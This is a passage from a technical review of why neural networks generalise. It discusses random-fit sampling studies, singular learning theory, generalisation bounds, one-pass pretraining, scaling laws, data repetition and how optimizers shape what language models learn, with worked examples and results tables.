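For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues replaced guessing with gradient-free searches. One changes a single weight at a time, and another tries random points near the best network so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. A local search, like SGD, follows a path from a starting point, so it can share some of SGD's biases. The results show that gradients are unnecessary for generalisation, which is a weaker claim than the volume hypothesis.

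### Larger training sets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. This avoids having to guess random weights until a network happens to fit the training data. On four tasks, the most common networks at low training loss did at least as well on test data as those that SGD found. The advantage was smaller in wide networks.

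Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the number of training examples explained the conflict with Peleg and Hein. They studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, using a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. As it runs, the walk estimates the volume of weight space at each pair of training and test accuracies, and is biased away from pairs with large estimates. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates give the relative volumes. The longest runs took 645 hours. The table shows results for their smallest network, which has about 76,000 weights. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the error of a typical random fit divided by that of gradient training.

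| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy of typical random fit | Accuracy of full-batch gradient training | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
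| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. In most of their comparisons, the accuracy gap between trained networks and random fits, measured in percentage points, does shrink with more data. But this gap has to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%, and on MNIST the ratio of the two error rates rose. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, both the gap and the ratio fell. The evidence for a general trend is therefore only suggestive. Full-batch training beat minibatch training in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so minibatch noise cannot explain the advantage of trained networks over random fits.

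Results on the effects of network size also conflict. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved results for guess and check in matrix factorisation that go against both of Peleg and Hein's findings.

| Study | Random fits in wider networks | Random fits in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, classifiers with up to 32 images | About the same | Worse |
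| Alexander and colleagues, matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues, binary networks with up to 600 images | Better | Mixed |

SGD improved with width in Peleg and Hein's experiments, although the probability of guessing a fit stayed constant. In those experiments, at least, the benefit of extra width came from the optimizer. They attribute the harm from extra depth to the architecture, because depth consistently made guessing worse, while SGD either got worse too or stayed the same.

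These results don't settle what happens in large networks. Each added training example makes networks that fit the data rarer, so sampling them takes more compute, and no sampler here can handle close to the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Language models don't fit their training text exactly, so a comparison would have to choose a loss threshold, and the result could depend on that choice.

### Why random fits can generalise

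A short calculation shows how volume can produce generalisation. Let p be the probability that random weights compute the true function, and call a function bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad function fits n independent, correctly labelled examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Weights that compute the true function always fit. Among all the weights that fit, the expected share of bad ones is therefore at most

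e^(−εn)/p.

If p is one in a million and ε is 2%, then with 1,000 examples at most about 0.2% of the fits are bad. With 500 examples, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only when the number of examples exceeds ln(1/p)/ε, and the number of weights affects it only through p.

The hard part is showing that p is not absurdly small. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assume that a narrow "teacher" network computes the true function, and count the ways a wide network can contain it. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and a teacher with ten neurons per layer. Only ten neurons need specific incoming weights, some copied from the teacher and the rest set to zero. The other 990 neurons can have any weights. If each weight is −1, 0 or 1, the layer adds 10,000 × ln 3, or about 11,000, to ln(1/p),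 compared with 1.1 million if every weight had to be right. Even so, an error of 10% would require about 110,000 examples for this layer alone.

The count relies on weights with discrete values, because exact copies of a teacher have zero volume when weights are continuous. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended it to continuous weights by letting every copied weight vary slightly and bounding the effect on the output. They proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the error of a random fit shrinks like wdWD/n, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network and W and D those of the large one. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong, their bound for deep networks with enough data is about Wq. For a width of 1,000, this bound is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, so it does not yet explain how networks generalise despite ordinary label noise.

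These theorems apply to SGD only if SGD samples fits roughly as random sampling does. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators* (2025) uses guess and check in its experiments on deep linear networks because SGD might favour particular parts of the set of fits. Mingard and colleagues (2021) trained networks many times and compared how often SGD found each function with that function's probability under random weights, given that the weights fit the data. The two agreed well enough that *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) cites the study as evidence that SGD may be an approximate Bayesian sampler. Peleg and Hein object that the comparison relies on an infinite-width approximation, which does not hold for practical networks. Their results also show that the scale of the starting weights can change which function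 SGD finds without affecting random sampling.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes which solutions a Bayesian learner favours. Such a learner follows no path through weight space. It starts with a prior distribution over weights and multiplies the probability of each setting w by exp(−nℓₙ(w)), where ℓₙ is the average loss on n examples. Let Zₙ(U) be the total of these products over a region U. The region's free energy is −log Zₙ(U), so a lower free energy means a higher probability after learning. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give the central formula for a region around a minimum u, which holds under certain technical conditions:

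−log Zₙ(U) = n ℓₙ(u) + λ(u) log n + smaller terms.

The local learning coefficient λ is low where the minimum is highly degenerate, meaning that the weights can change a lot with almost no change in loss. For a single weight w with loss w², λ is 1/2 and the loss stays below 0.0001 for w between −0.01 and 0.01. With loss w⁴, λ is 1/4 and that range widens to between −0.1 and 0.1.

The formula trades accuracy against simplicity. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a coefficient lower by 10. The extra loss adds 0.01n to its free energy and the lower coefficient subtracts 10 log n, so the simpler solution has the lower free energy until n reaches about 9,100, after which the more accurate one does. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that the simpler solution may not be the one developers intended. They also acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable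 weights, but report that the theory has been a useful guide to how networks develop internal structure.

In 2026, commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* debated whether this theory explains why SGD generalises. One argued that it does, because simpler functions need fewer precisely set weights, so they fill more volume in weight space and SGD finds them first. Others replied that the theory describes Bayesian learning and that SGD is a different procedure. A commenter sympathetic to the theory agreed, but expected posterior probabilities to govern SGD's paths to a significant degree. Another objection, which applies even to Bayesian learning, is that showing a network's prior strongly favours some solutions does not show that those solutions are good.

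The commenters also disagreed about whether the formula applies to overparametrised networks. It becomes accurate as n grows while the network stays fixed, but overparametrised networks are large relative to n. A defender answered that scientists often use such expansions successfully at finite n, and that experiments must decide where they work. A critic guessed that Bayesian networks already generalise at sample sizes where the "smaller terms" are still the larger ones. The critic also considered a learner that accepts any weights whose outputs fall within a fixed tolerance of the labels. The loss, counted as the number of mistakes, is then constant inside the accepted region, and it is unclear what the formula can add. The defender's point about finite n is fair, but the step from Bayesian learning to SGD remains a conjecture.

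### Soft preferences and existing bounds

Wilson argues that established theory can already explain the generalisation puzzle, and has shown that double descent also occurs in linear models. On this view, a learner can generalise well with a very flexible set of possible functions if it has a soft preference for simple ones that fit the data. One of Wilson's examples is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It can fit pure noise, yet it learns a simple curve when the data follow one, which mirrors the random-label experiments.

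The supporting theory includes a classical bound. Give every function h in a countable set a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If a trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, we can set P(h) = 2^(−10,000). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, its error is then at most 26 percentage points above its training error, however many weights it has. Unlike a uniform convergence bound, this bound differs from function to function. However, P can be any distribution fixed in advance, including one that favours complicated functions. The bound is good only if P favours functions like the one that training finds, so the separate premise about the data that Sterkenburg and colleagues asked for is still necessary.

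Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a newer bound that also depends on the individual trained network. For fully connected networks, the gap between test and training loss is at most roughly

√[(1/n) Σ (inputs + outputs of the layer) × (effective dimension of its input features)],

where the sum runs over the layers and the effective dimension is the number of directions that the features really use. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs contains a million weights, but if its features use only five directions, it adds just 10,000 to the sum. Computing this bound from the training data alone requires a further condition, which Li and Xu leave as an open problem.

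Both bounds apply to a trained network however it was trained, so neither shows whether the architecture or the optimizer made the network simple. Li and Xu's experiments suggest that both contribute. Their complexity measure fell as networks grew larger, and SGD with momentum reduced it during training.

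## Training that sees each example once

Sampling experiments and margin theorems compare networks that fit a fixed training set. Large language models usually have no such set to fit, because in standard pretraining a model makes about one pass through a long stream of text. It learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one).

### What a fresh batch changes

Let R(θ) be the expected loss, meaning the average over everything the data source could produce. The weights at step k depend only on earlier batches. A fresh batch is therefore independent of them, and its gradient equals ∇R(θₖ) on average. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, write the SGD update as

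θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η(∇R(θₖ) + ξₖ),

where the noise ξₖ has mean zero and a variance inversely proportional to the batch size. The equation fails from the second pass onwards, because the weights then already contain information about the examples. A network that fits its training set exactly, for example, gets no gradient from it even if ∇R is large.

The loss on each new batch, measured before the weights are updated, is likewise an unbiased estimate of the test loss. There is therefore no generalisation gap, apart from the effect of duplicated passages.

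When training reuses examples, it matters which solution the optimizer reaches, because two networks can have the same training loss and different test losses. One-pass training lowers the expected loss directly, and two networks with the same expected loss do equally well on the test distribution by definition. The dynamics still determine which weights training reaches. For example, suppose a network has two hidden neurons that square their weighted input, so that its output is ½(w₁² + w₂²)x², and the target is x². Every point on the circle w₁² + w₂² = 2 is an exact solution. Gradient flow moves the weights in a straight line to the nearest one, for example from (0.3, 0.4) to about (0.85, 1.13). *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rule for wider networks of this kind, which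 end at the solution closest to their random start. But all these solutions compute the same function, so which one training reaches has no effect on predictions.

The remaining questions are how fast the loss falls, in what order a network learns different abilities, and what it does with inputs unlike its training data. Speed matters more than in training that repeats examples, because every step uses up data. A network that learns in fewer steps also generalises better from a given amount of text.

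The order of learning matters because the run ends before the network has learned everything. Bocchi and colleagues studied student networks that learn to imitate a teacher network of the same type. In these networks, the sizes of the student's weights adjust quickly, and then the loss stays on a plateau while its neurons slowly turn towards the teacher's directions. If the run ends on the plateau, the student has learned almost nothing about those directions. Extra neurons shorten the plateau only modestly, mainly by raising the chance that one of them starts out pointing in the right direction.

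Fresh examples constrain the learned function only on inputs the data source produces, so they don't determine how the model behaves on unusual inputs. Two models with equal expected loss can disagree completely on an input that the source almost never generates.

### Ordinary training compared with an idealised single pass

One-pass training may also help explain training with many passes. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, split the test error of an ordinary network after t steps into two parts:

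test error = test error of the same network trained on fresh data for t steps + the remaining gap.

If the gap is small, a network generalises well because it learns quickly from fresh data.

"The Deep Bootstrap Framework" compared training on repeated images with training on fresh ones. This required far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so about six million similar ones were generated with a diffusion model and labelled by a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. Each network was trained twice with the same settings, once on 50,000 images for 100 epochs and once on five million images in a single pass. Both runs stopped early if the 100-epoch run reached 1% training error. The runs were compared on soft error, which is one minus the average probability that the network gives to the correct class. For 500 random convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million weights, the two soft errors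 were often within 3%. Results were similar on real photographs of dogs and birds, although those experiments approximated fresh data more roughly.

A convolutional network and a fully connected one both reached almost zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network generalised much better. The fully connected network could represent every function the convolutional one could, so the usual explanation is that the implicit bias of SGD leads to a better fit in the convolutional network. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the convolutional network also learned much faster from fresh images, and that its test error was nearly the same whether it trained on fresh images or reused the same 50,000. Its advantage therefore does not depend on which exact fit SGD finds. The benefit of data augmentation has a similar explanation. Random crops and flips barely changed how a ResNet-18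 learned from fresh images, but when it reused a fixed training set, they delayed the point at which it fitted that set, which gave it longer to improve.

The framework leaves open why some networks learn quickly from fresh data. The agreement between the two runs also depends on the measure. Their test losses differed drastically because the ordinary network's weights kept growing after it had fitted the data. The gap between the runs was larger with few examples or without augmentation, and it can be large even in linear regression. Agreement within 3% also does not rule out that the optimizer favors some solutions over others, since the small-batch bias that Geiping and colleagues isolated on CIFAR-10 had an effect smaller than 3%.

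### Minibatch noise without repeated data

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether minibatch noise still helps when no training example is repeated. They varied the batch size in three pairs of experiments.

| Network | Fresh or nearly fresh data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | The synthetic images from the Deep Bootstrap study | 50,000 of those images |
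| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet, ten passes with augmentation | A tenth of ImageNet |
| GPT-2-small, 124 million weights | C4, a large collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 |

On repeated data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but then stopped improving, and small batches reached a lower final loss. On fresh data, larger batches consistently had a lower test loss after the same number of steps. This comparison favours large batches because they use more data per step. On fresh data, small batches can still be the better choice for a fixed amount of data or computation, but because they use it more efficiently rather than because they find a better kind of solution.

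A second experiment tested whether noise changes the path that training follows. Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through. The loss dropped sharply and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start. They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible next token. After the switch, the model differed from a large-batch model at the same loss about as much as two large-batch models with different random seeds differed from each other. Vyas and colleagues conclude that SGD on fresh data takes noisy steps along the path that noiseless gradient descent would follow, which they call the golden path.

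The effect of gradient noise can be temporary, as it is for the quadratic loss ½λw². Each step changes w to (1 − ηλ)w − ηξ, where η is the learning rate and ξ is the noise. The noise averages to zero, so it doesn't change the average path, but it adds variance to w, which raises the expected loss. Once the noise stops, each step multiplies the variance by (1 − ηλ)². For ηλ = 0.1, about 1% of the variance remains after 22 steps.

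Real networks also have directions with very low curvature, in which the noise takes longer to fade. Wang and colleagues analysed a regression model with many such directions, whose curvatures fall as 1, 2^(−β), 3^(−β) and so on. The effect of noise from a time u ago is then proportional to

(u + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β)).

For β = 1.5, the small-batch phase's contribution to the loss falls by at least 90% within 1,000/η steps of the switch.

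They then tested the prediction on language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. The loss again joined the large-batch curve soon after the switch, whether it came early or late. Late switches did better than early switches and constant batch sizes in every setting, because small batches allow more steps for the same data while the gradient is still strong relative to the noise.

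This is good evidence that the effect of batch noise on the loss is temporary at a realistic scale. The evidence for the stronger claim about predictions comes from the two smaller networks that Vyas and colleagues tested. Both studies varied the batch size, so they provide little evidence about biases from the learning rate or from the choice between Adam and Muon. Vyas and colleagues also found that weight decay, which normally prevents overfitting, can improve one-pass training even though overfitting isn't a problem there.

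### The Discretization Hypothesis

Simon and colleagues place such findings in a broader conjecture, the Discretization Hypothesis. Many theorists assume that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite ideal, much as a computer approximates a continuous equation on a grid, where a finer grid is more accurate but takes more computation. Under the hypothesis, finite width and depth, and possibly finite step size, batch size and dataset size, save computation, memory or data but typically make the result worse. A finite-size effect with a general benefit that can't be obtained any other way would refute the hypothesis.

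The one-pass results fit the hypothesis, since smaller batches only added error to each step. Noise does help in multi-pass training, but this need not contradict the hypothesis. The advantage of small batches disappeared when Vyas and colleagues supplied fresh data, so the noise seems to offset the damage from another approximation, the finite dataset. On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues obtained the benefit with a gradient-norm penalty instead.

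Large steps are a harder case for the hypothesis, because their bias towards low curvature disappears in the gradient-flow limit. A defender can answer that the central flow's explicit curvature penalty provides the same benefit. But if benefits with explicit substitutes never count against the hypothesis, very little could refute it.

It also matters which infinite limit a finite network approximates. A finite network that outperforms the lazy infinite-width limit doesn't contradict the hypothesis, since the rich limit may do better still. Infinitely deep residual networks also have two limits, depending on whether each layer's contribution shrinks with the depth or with its square root. The two limits lead to different solutions in transformers, and Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which is more important. They acknowledge that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely.

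### Scaling laws and their exponents

The most reliable description of how fast loss falls in one-pass training is empirical. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the standard formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the added loss from having a finite model and from having finite data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 in the study that introduced the Chinchilla model. Their values give the following losses.

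| Parameters | Tokens | Cost of finite model | Cost of finite data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.16 | 0.54 | 2.39 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 2.33 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the models in the two middle rows take the same amount of compute to train. Small differences in the exponents greatly change the predictions. Halving the part of the loss due to finite data takes about 12 times as much text if β is 0.28, but 6.5 times as much if it is 0.37, the value from a later reanalysis of the same study.

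Theory cannot yet predict these exponents for realistic networks. Candidate explanations include the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary and power laws in the frequency or difficulty of subtasks. Simon and colleagues consider predicting the values of exponents in advance to be the decisive test, and report that no framework passes it robustly. In the regression model of Wang and colleagues, the exponent follows from the data. On hard tasks, the excess loss falls at best as D^(−s), where s measures how much of the target lies in the model's strongest features. But that model's features are fixed, whereas a language model learns its features during training, so s is not known in advance.

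In a one-layer model, Lee and colleagues found that the loss falls with the amount of data at a common exponent near one third for seven optimizers, and they explain why. In their analysis, the loss from weights that are too short falls with training time as t^(−a), and the loss from weights that point the wrong way falls as t^(−b). A larger learning rate makes the weights grow faster but adds more error in direction, so a well-tuned run balances the two. The analysis predicts that the tuned loss falls with the amount of data at the exponent (2a + b)/3, and that 2a + b = 1 for every optimizer, which makes the exponent one third. The measured values of a and b were 0.35 and 0.33 for SGD and 0.48 and 0.08 for Adam. These imply data exponents of 0.34 and 0.35, and direct measurement gave 0.341 for both.

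Learning-rate schedules lowered the loss by 30% to 60% without changing the exponent, provided the peak rate stayed bounded. The exponent of one third also falls within the range for language models, 0.28 to 0.37. This match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the model has a single layer, no weight decay and only one possible answer for each input. Its best learning rate for Adam falls as D^(−0.25), while an earlier study of language models found about D^(−0.32). The exponent also depends on the data, and would exceed one third under every optimizer if fewer examples lay close to the boundary between two answers.

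Comparisons on actual language models suggest that the optimizer has a modest effect on training speed. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. In the smallest models, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens to reach the same loss as Muon and other methods that treat weights as matrices, but in the largest it needed only about 1.1 times as many. If the loss added by finite data shrinks with the cube root of the number of tokens, these speedups reduce it by 11% and 3%. Many published twofold speedups came from poorly tuned baselines. In one widely used recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate doubled training speed.

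Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models and datasets grew together, whereas it should grow if Muon had a better data exponent. However, they extrapolated the settings for the largest models from smaller ones, and less exact tuning could explain part of the decline.

### When the text runs out

Fresh text is running short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%. At those rates, computation would grow about 1,000-fold in five years, but text by only 16%. Developers can use the extra computation by training larger models for more epochs, which brings back overfitting.

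Kim and colleagues simulated this future by limiting training to 200 million tokens. With standard settings, the test loss eventually rose when they added epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay for the larger models was 3.2, about thirty times the usual 0.1. The loss now fell steadily with model size, close to

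3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. They also trained several models separately and averaged their outputs, a method called ensembling. The table shows the lowest loss they estimated for each approach.

| Approach with 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standard settings, tuned size and epochs | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many models with 300 million parameters each | 3.27 |
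| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 |

The standard approach would need about 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. That figure relies on fitting curves to a few points and extrapolating twice. The best ensemble that was actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard approach would with 3.75 times as much text.

Ensembling works only if the models make different errors. Changing only the data order or only the starting weights gave most of the benefit, so the details of a run again affect which function the model learns. The best ensemble members trained for more epochs with less weight decay than the best single model. Kim and colleagues suggest that overfitting may help each member learn a different aspect of the data.

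Repeated text is still worth a lot at first. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs both with a single pass over the same text and with fresh text at equal computation. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens dropped to half that of fresh ones after about five epochs in runs with 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten in runs with 300. They fitted the extra loss from repetition, relative to fresh text, as

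0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens,

in bits per byte of text. Five epochs over one billion tokens cost about 0.004 for a model with 50 million parameters and 0.034 for one with 400 million. Large models therefore tolerate less repetition of the same text. In a separate experiment with a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at two billion.

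About a quarter of the runs on repeated text that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Earlier scaling laws imply that repetition can never do harm, because they count each repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one. The order of the repeats also matters. Replaying each portion several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out, although the model saw the same text equally often.

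These limits depend on the training settings. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, but Kim and colleagues' best models with strong weight decay trained for 8 to 16 epochs on a much smaller corpus. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a weight decay of 1.0 reduced the measured overfitting penalty by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding random masking to training with strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

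Repeating examples can work better than training on fresh ones, at least when the model has already learned most of what it needs. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes over 200 worked solutions with one pass over larger sets, using the same number of updates to a pretrained model with seven billion parameters. Repetition led to better reasoning and less loss of general knowledge.

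## Models with equal loss that behave differently

Two language models with the same expected loss can differ in which facts they know, which patterns they rely on, how they handle unusual inputs and how well they respond to further training. Researchers disagree about how much the optimizer controls these differences. The evidence is easy to misread because switching optimizers usually also changes the loss, and a lower loss improves most abilities on its own.

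### Choosing an optimizer for the solution it finds

Pascanu and colleagues argue that developers should choose an optimizer for the kind of solution it finds as well as for its speed. A network's architecture limits the functions it can represent, and the training procedure further limits which of those it can reach from its starting weights. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, can in principle represent any computation. But their gradients can vanish over long sequences, so gradient descent may be unable to find some of those computations. Developers who compare architectures only by what they can represent may therefore choose the wrong one.

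Their first example concerns forgetting. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, whereas Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer from 2018, also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Pascanu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They started SGD, AdamW and Shampoo from the same weights, tuned each optimizer's settings separately, and stopped training on each version when test error was lowest. At the end, the network trained with Shampoo had the best average result over the three versions because it had forgotten less of the earlier ones.

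A second test trained a two-layer network on the digits 0 and 1 for one epoch, then on 2 and 3, and so on. The network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help, so large steps alone do not explain its forgetting.

Pascanu and colleagues suggest that when an optimizer treats weights independently, several weights move to correct the same error and overshoot, and that this wasted movement spreads the network's representations over more directions and disturbs what it learned earlier. Consistent with this explanation, networks trained with Shampoo had hidden representations that occupied fewer directions and overlapped less between different digits. The tests are good evidence that the optimizer affects forgetting in small networks, but they don't rule out other differences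 between the optimizers as the cause.

Their second example is an optimizer for sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. It multiplies each weight's gradient by |θ|^β, with β > 0, so small weights barely move unless nothing else can reduce the loss. In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and target 5, gradient descent ends near (1, 2) if both weights start at 0.01. From the same start, the sparse optimizer with β = 1 and small steps makes the second weight grow at twice the first one's exponential rate, and training ends near (0.16, 2.42). A diagonal linear network with a small starting scale reached the same point.

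The idea comes from Powerpropagation, a method that replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), where α > 1, and leaves the optimizer unchanged. For small steps, this is equivalent to setting β = 2 − 2/α. Networks trained with Powerpropagation kept their accuracy after their smallest weights were removed, but they needed careful tuning to converge. Much of the benefit was lost with ordinary Adam, because its rescaling speeds up the small weights again.

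Pascanu and colleagues consider two counterarguments, the first of which follows from this equivalence. If a change to the model can produce the same bias, there may be no reason to put it in the optimizer. They accept the premise but reply that some biases are easier to express as update rules. Also, developers who fine-tune a large pretrained model cannot redesign its architecture, but they can choose how to update it.

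The second counterargument is that researchers should let models learn from data instead of designing biases by hand. Pascanu and colleagues reply that every training method already has biases, so it is better to understand and use them. That is a fair reason to study optimizers, but it does not show that a deliberately chosen bias will work better than an accidental one. Which of the two works better depends on the task.

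### Equal pretraining loss, different benchmark results

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration that language models with equal pretraining loss can differ in downstream performance. On simplified datasets where models could reach the lowest possible pretraining loss, downstream performance at that minimum still varied with training length, model size and training algorithm. Flatter solutions tended to transfer better. Real pretraining stops well above its minimum, however, so the result did not establish how large such differences are in practice.

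Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, looked for the effect in ordinary pretraining, with models of 130 million to three billion parameters. Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code, and each source has its own loss with its own minimum. The average loss can be low at a point close to all these minima, or at a point far from each of them if those minima are deep enough. Chen and colleagues expected solutions close to all the minima to do better on new tasks.

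They proved this for a simple case. Suppose each task has the loss

(a/2)‖θ − θ*‖² + c,

where the best weights θ* vary between tasks with total variance σ². Pretraining on K tasks ends at the average of their best weights. The expected loss on a new task from the same distribution then exceeds the expected pretraining loss by

aσ²/K.

With a = 1 and K = 10, two solutions can have the same expected pretraining loss of 2.00 but different expected losses on a new task. A solution with scattered minima (σ² = 1) and c = 1.55 has an expected loss of 2.10 on the new task, while one with close minima (σ² = 0.2) and c = 1.91 has an expected loss of 2.02. The theorem assumes that new tasks resemble the pretraining tasks, and the advantage of close minima shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

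Finding each source's minimum during training would be far too slow, so the Nexus algorithm makes the gradients of different batches point in similar directions instead. Each update has three steps:

1. Copy the current weights.
2. Update the copy on several small batches in turn, moving it a fixed distance γ against each batch's gradient.
3. Give the copy's total displacement to AdamW in place of the usual gradient, and let AdamW update the original weights.

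The order of the batches produces the alignment. Let n₁ and n₂ be the gradients of two batches, scaled to length one. After the first step, the second gradient is about n₂ − γJ₂n₁, where J₂ is the matrix of derivatives of n₂. Averaged over both orders, the total displacement is −γ times

n₁ + n₂ − (γ/2)(J₂n₁ + J₁n₂).

The last bracket is approximately the gradient of n₁ · n₂, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Moving in this direction therefore lowers both losses and increases the cosine. Standard training computes both gradients at the same weights, so it lacks the extra term. Nexus needs a second copy of the weights but no additional gradient computations.

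The table shows results for the three-billion-parameter model under two learning-rate schedules. One keeps the rate constant for most of training and then lowers it, and the other lowers it gradually along a cosine curve. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH500 contains harder ones. The averages cover eight benchmarks.

| Schedule | Optimizer | Pretraining loss | Average benchmark loss | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average accuracy |
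|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, then lowered | AdamW | 1.606 | 1.633 | 44% | 32% | 37.1% |
| Constant, then lowered | Nexus | 1.602 | 1.601 | 59% | 40% | 40.3% |
| Cosine | AdamW | 1.526 | 1.572 | 60% | 32% | 41.0% |
| Cosine | Nexus | 1.528 | 1.541 | 59% | 41% | 43.4% |

Nexus's gain of 15 percentage points on GSM8K disappears under the cosine schedule. Switching AdamW to that schedule raised its score by 16 points. The benchmark losses are stronger evidence than any single score. Nexus lowered them by about 0.03 under both schedules, although its pretraining loss was almost equal to AdamW's, and slightly higher in the cosine runs. The change of schedule lowered AdamW's benchmark loss by 0.06, about twice as much, but it also lowered the pretraining loss by 0.08.

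The average gain in accuracy also grew with model size, from 0.8 points at 130 million parameters to 3.2 at the largest size. With twice as much training text, the largest model still gained 3.7 points. These results come from one proprietary dataset, and the tables do not show the variation between repeated runs. Chen and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 from four values because it was the largest that preserved the pretraining loss. It also gave the highest benchmark accuracy in the same setting, so the reported gain may be slightly too high, but the two smaller values also beat AdamW.

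The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Nexus made pretraining gradients more similar to one another, and the trained weights were slightly closer to the minima of most benchmark tasks. But on GSM8K, which had the largest gain, the similarity between the task's gradient and the pretraining gradient fell from 0.037 to 0.033. The distance to GSM8K's minimum shrank by about 3%. Nexus does seem to change what a model learns at a given pretraining loss, but gradient alignment may not be the reason.

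Unlike Nexus, which was designed to change the solution, Muon was designed for speed. Chen and colleagues found that Muon has no advantage comparable to Nexus's at equal pretraining loss. When they plotted average benchmark loss against pretraining loss at successive stages of training, the curves for Adam and Muon almost coincided. Muon's benchmark accuracy was 2.3 points higher than AdamW's, but its pretraining loss was also 0.029 lower.

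### Optimizers that shift every loss by the same amount

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, also found that ordinary optimizers have similar effects, using a more detailed comparison. They measured the loss on each held-out token. Relative generalization invariance holds between two models, with weights θ and θ′, if

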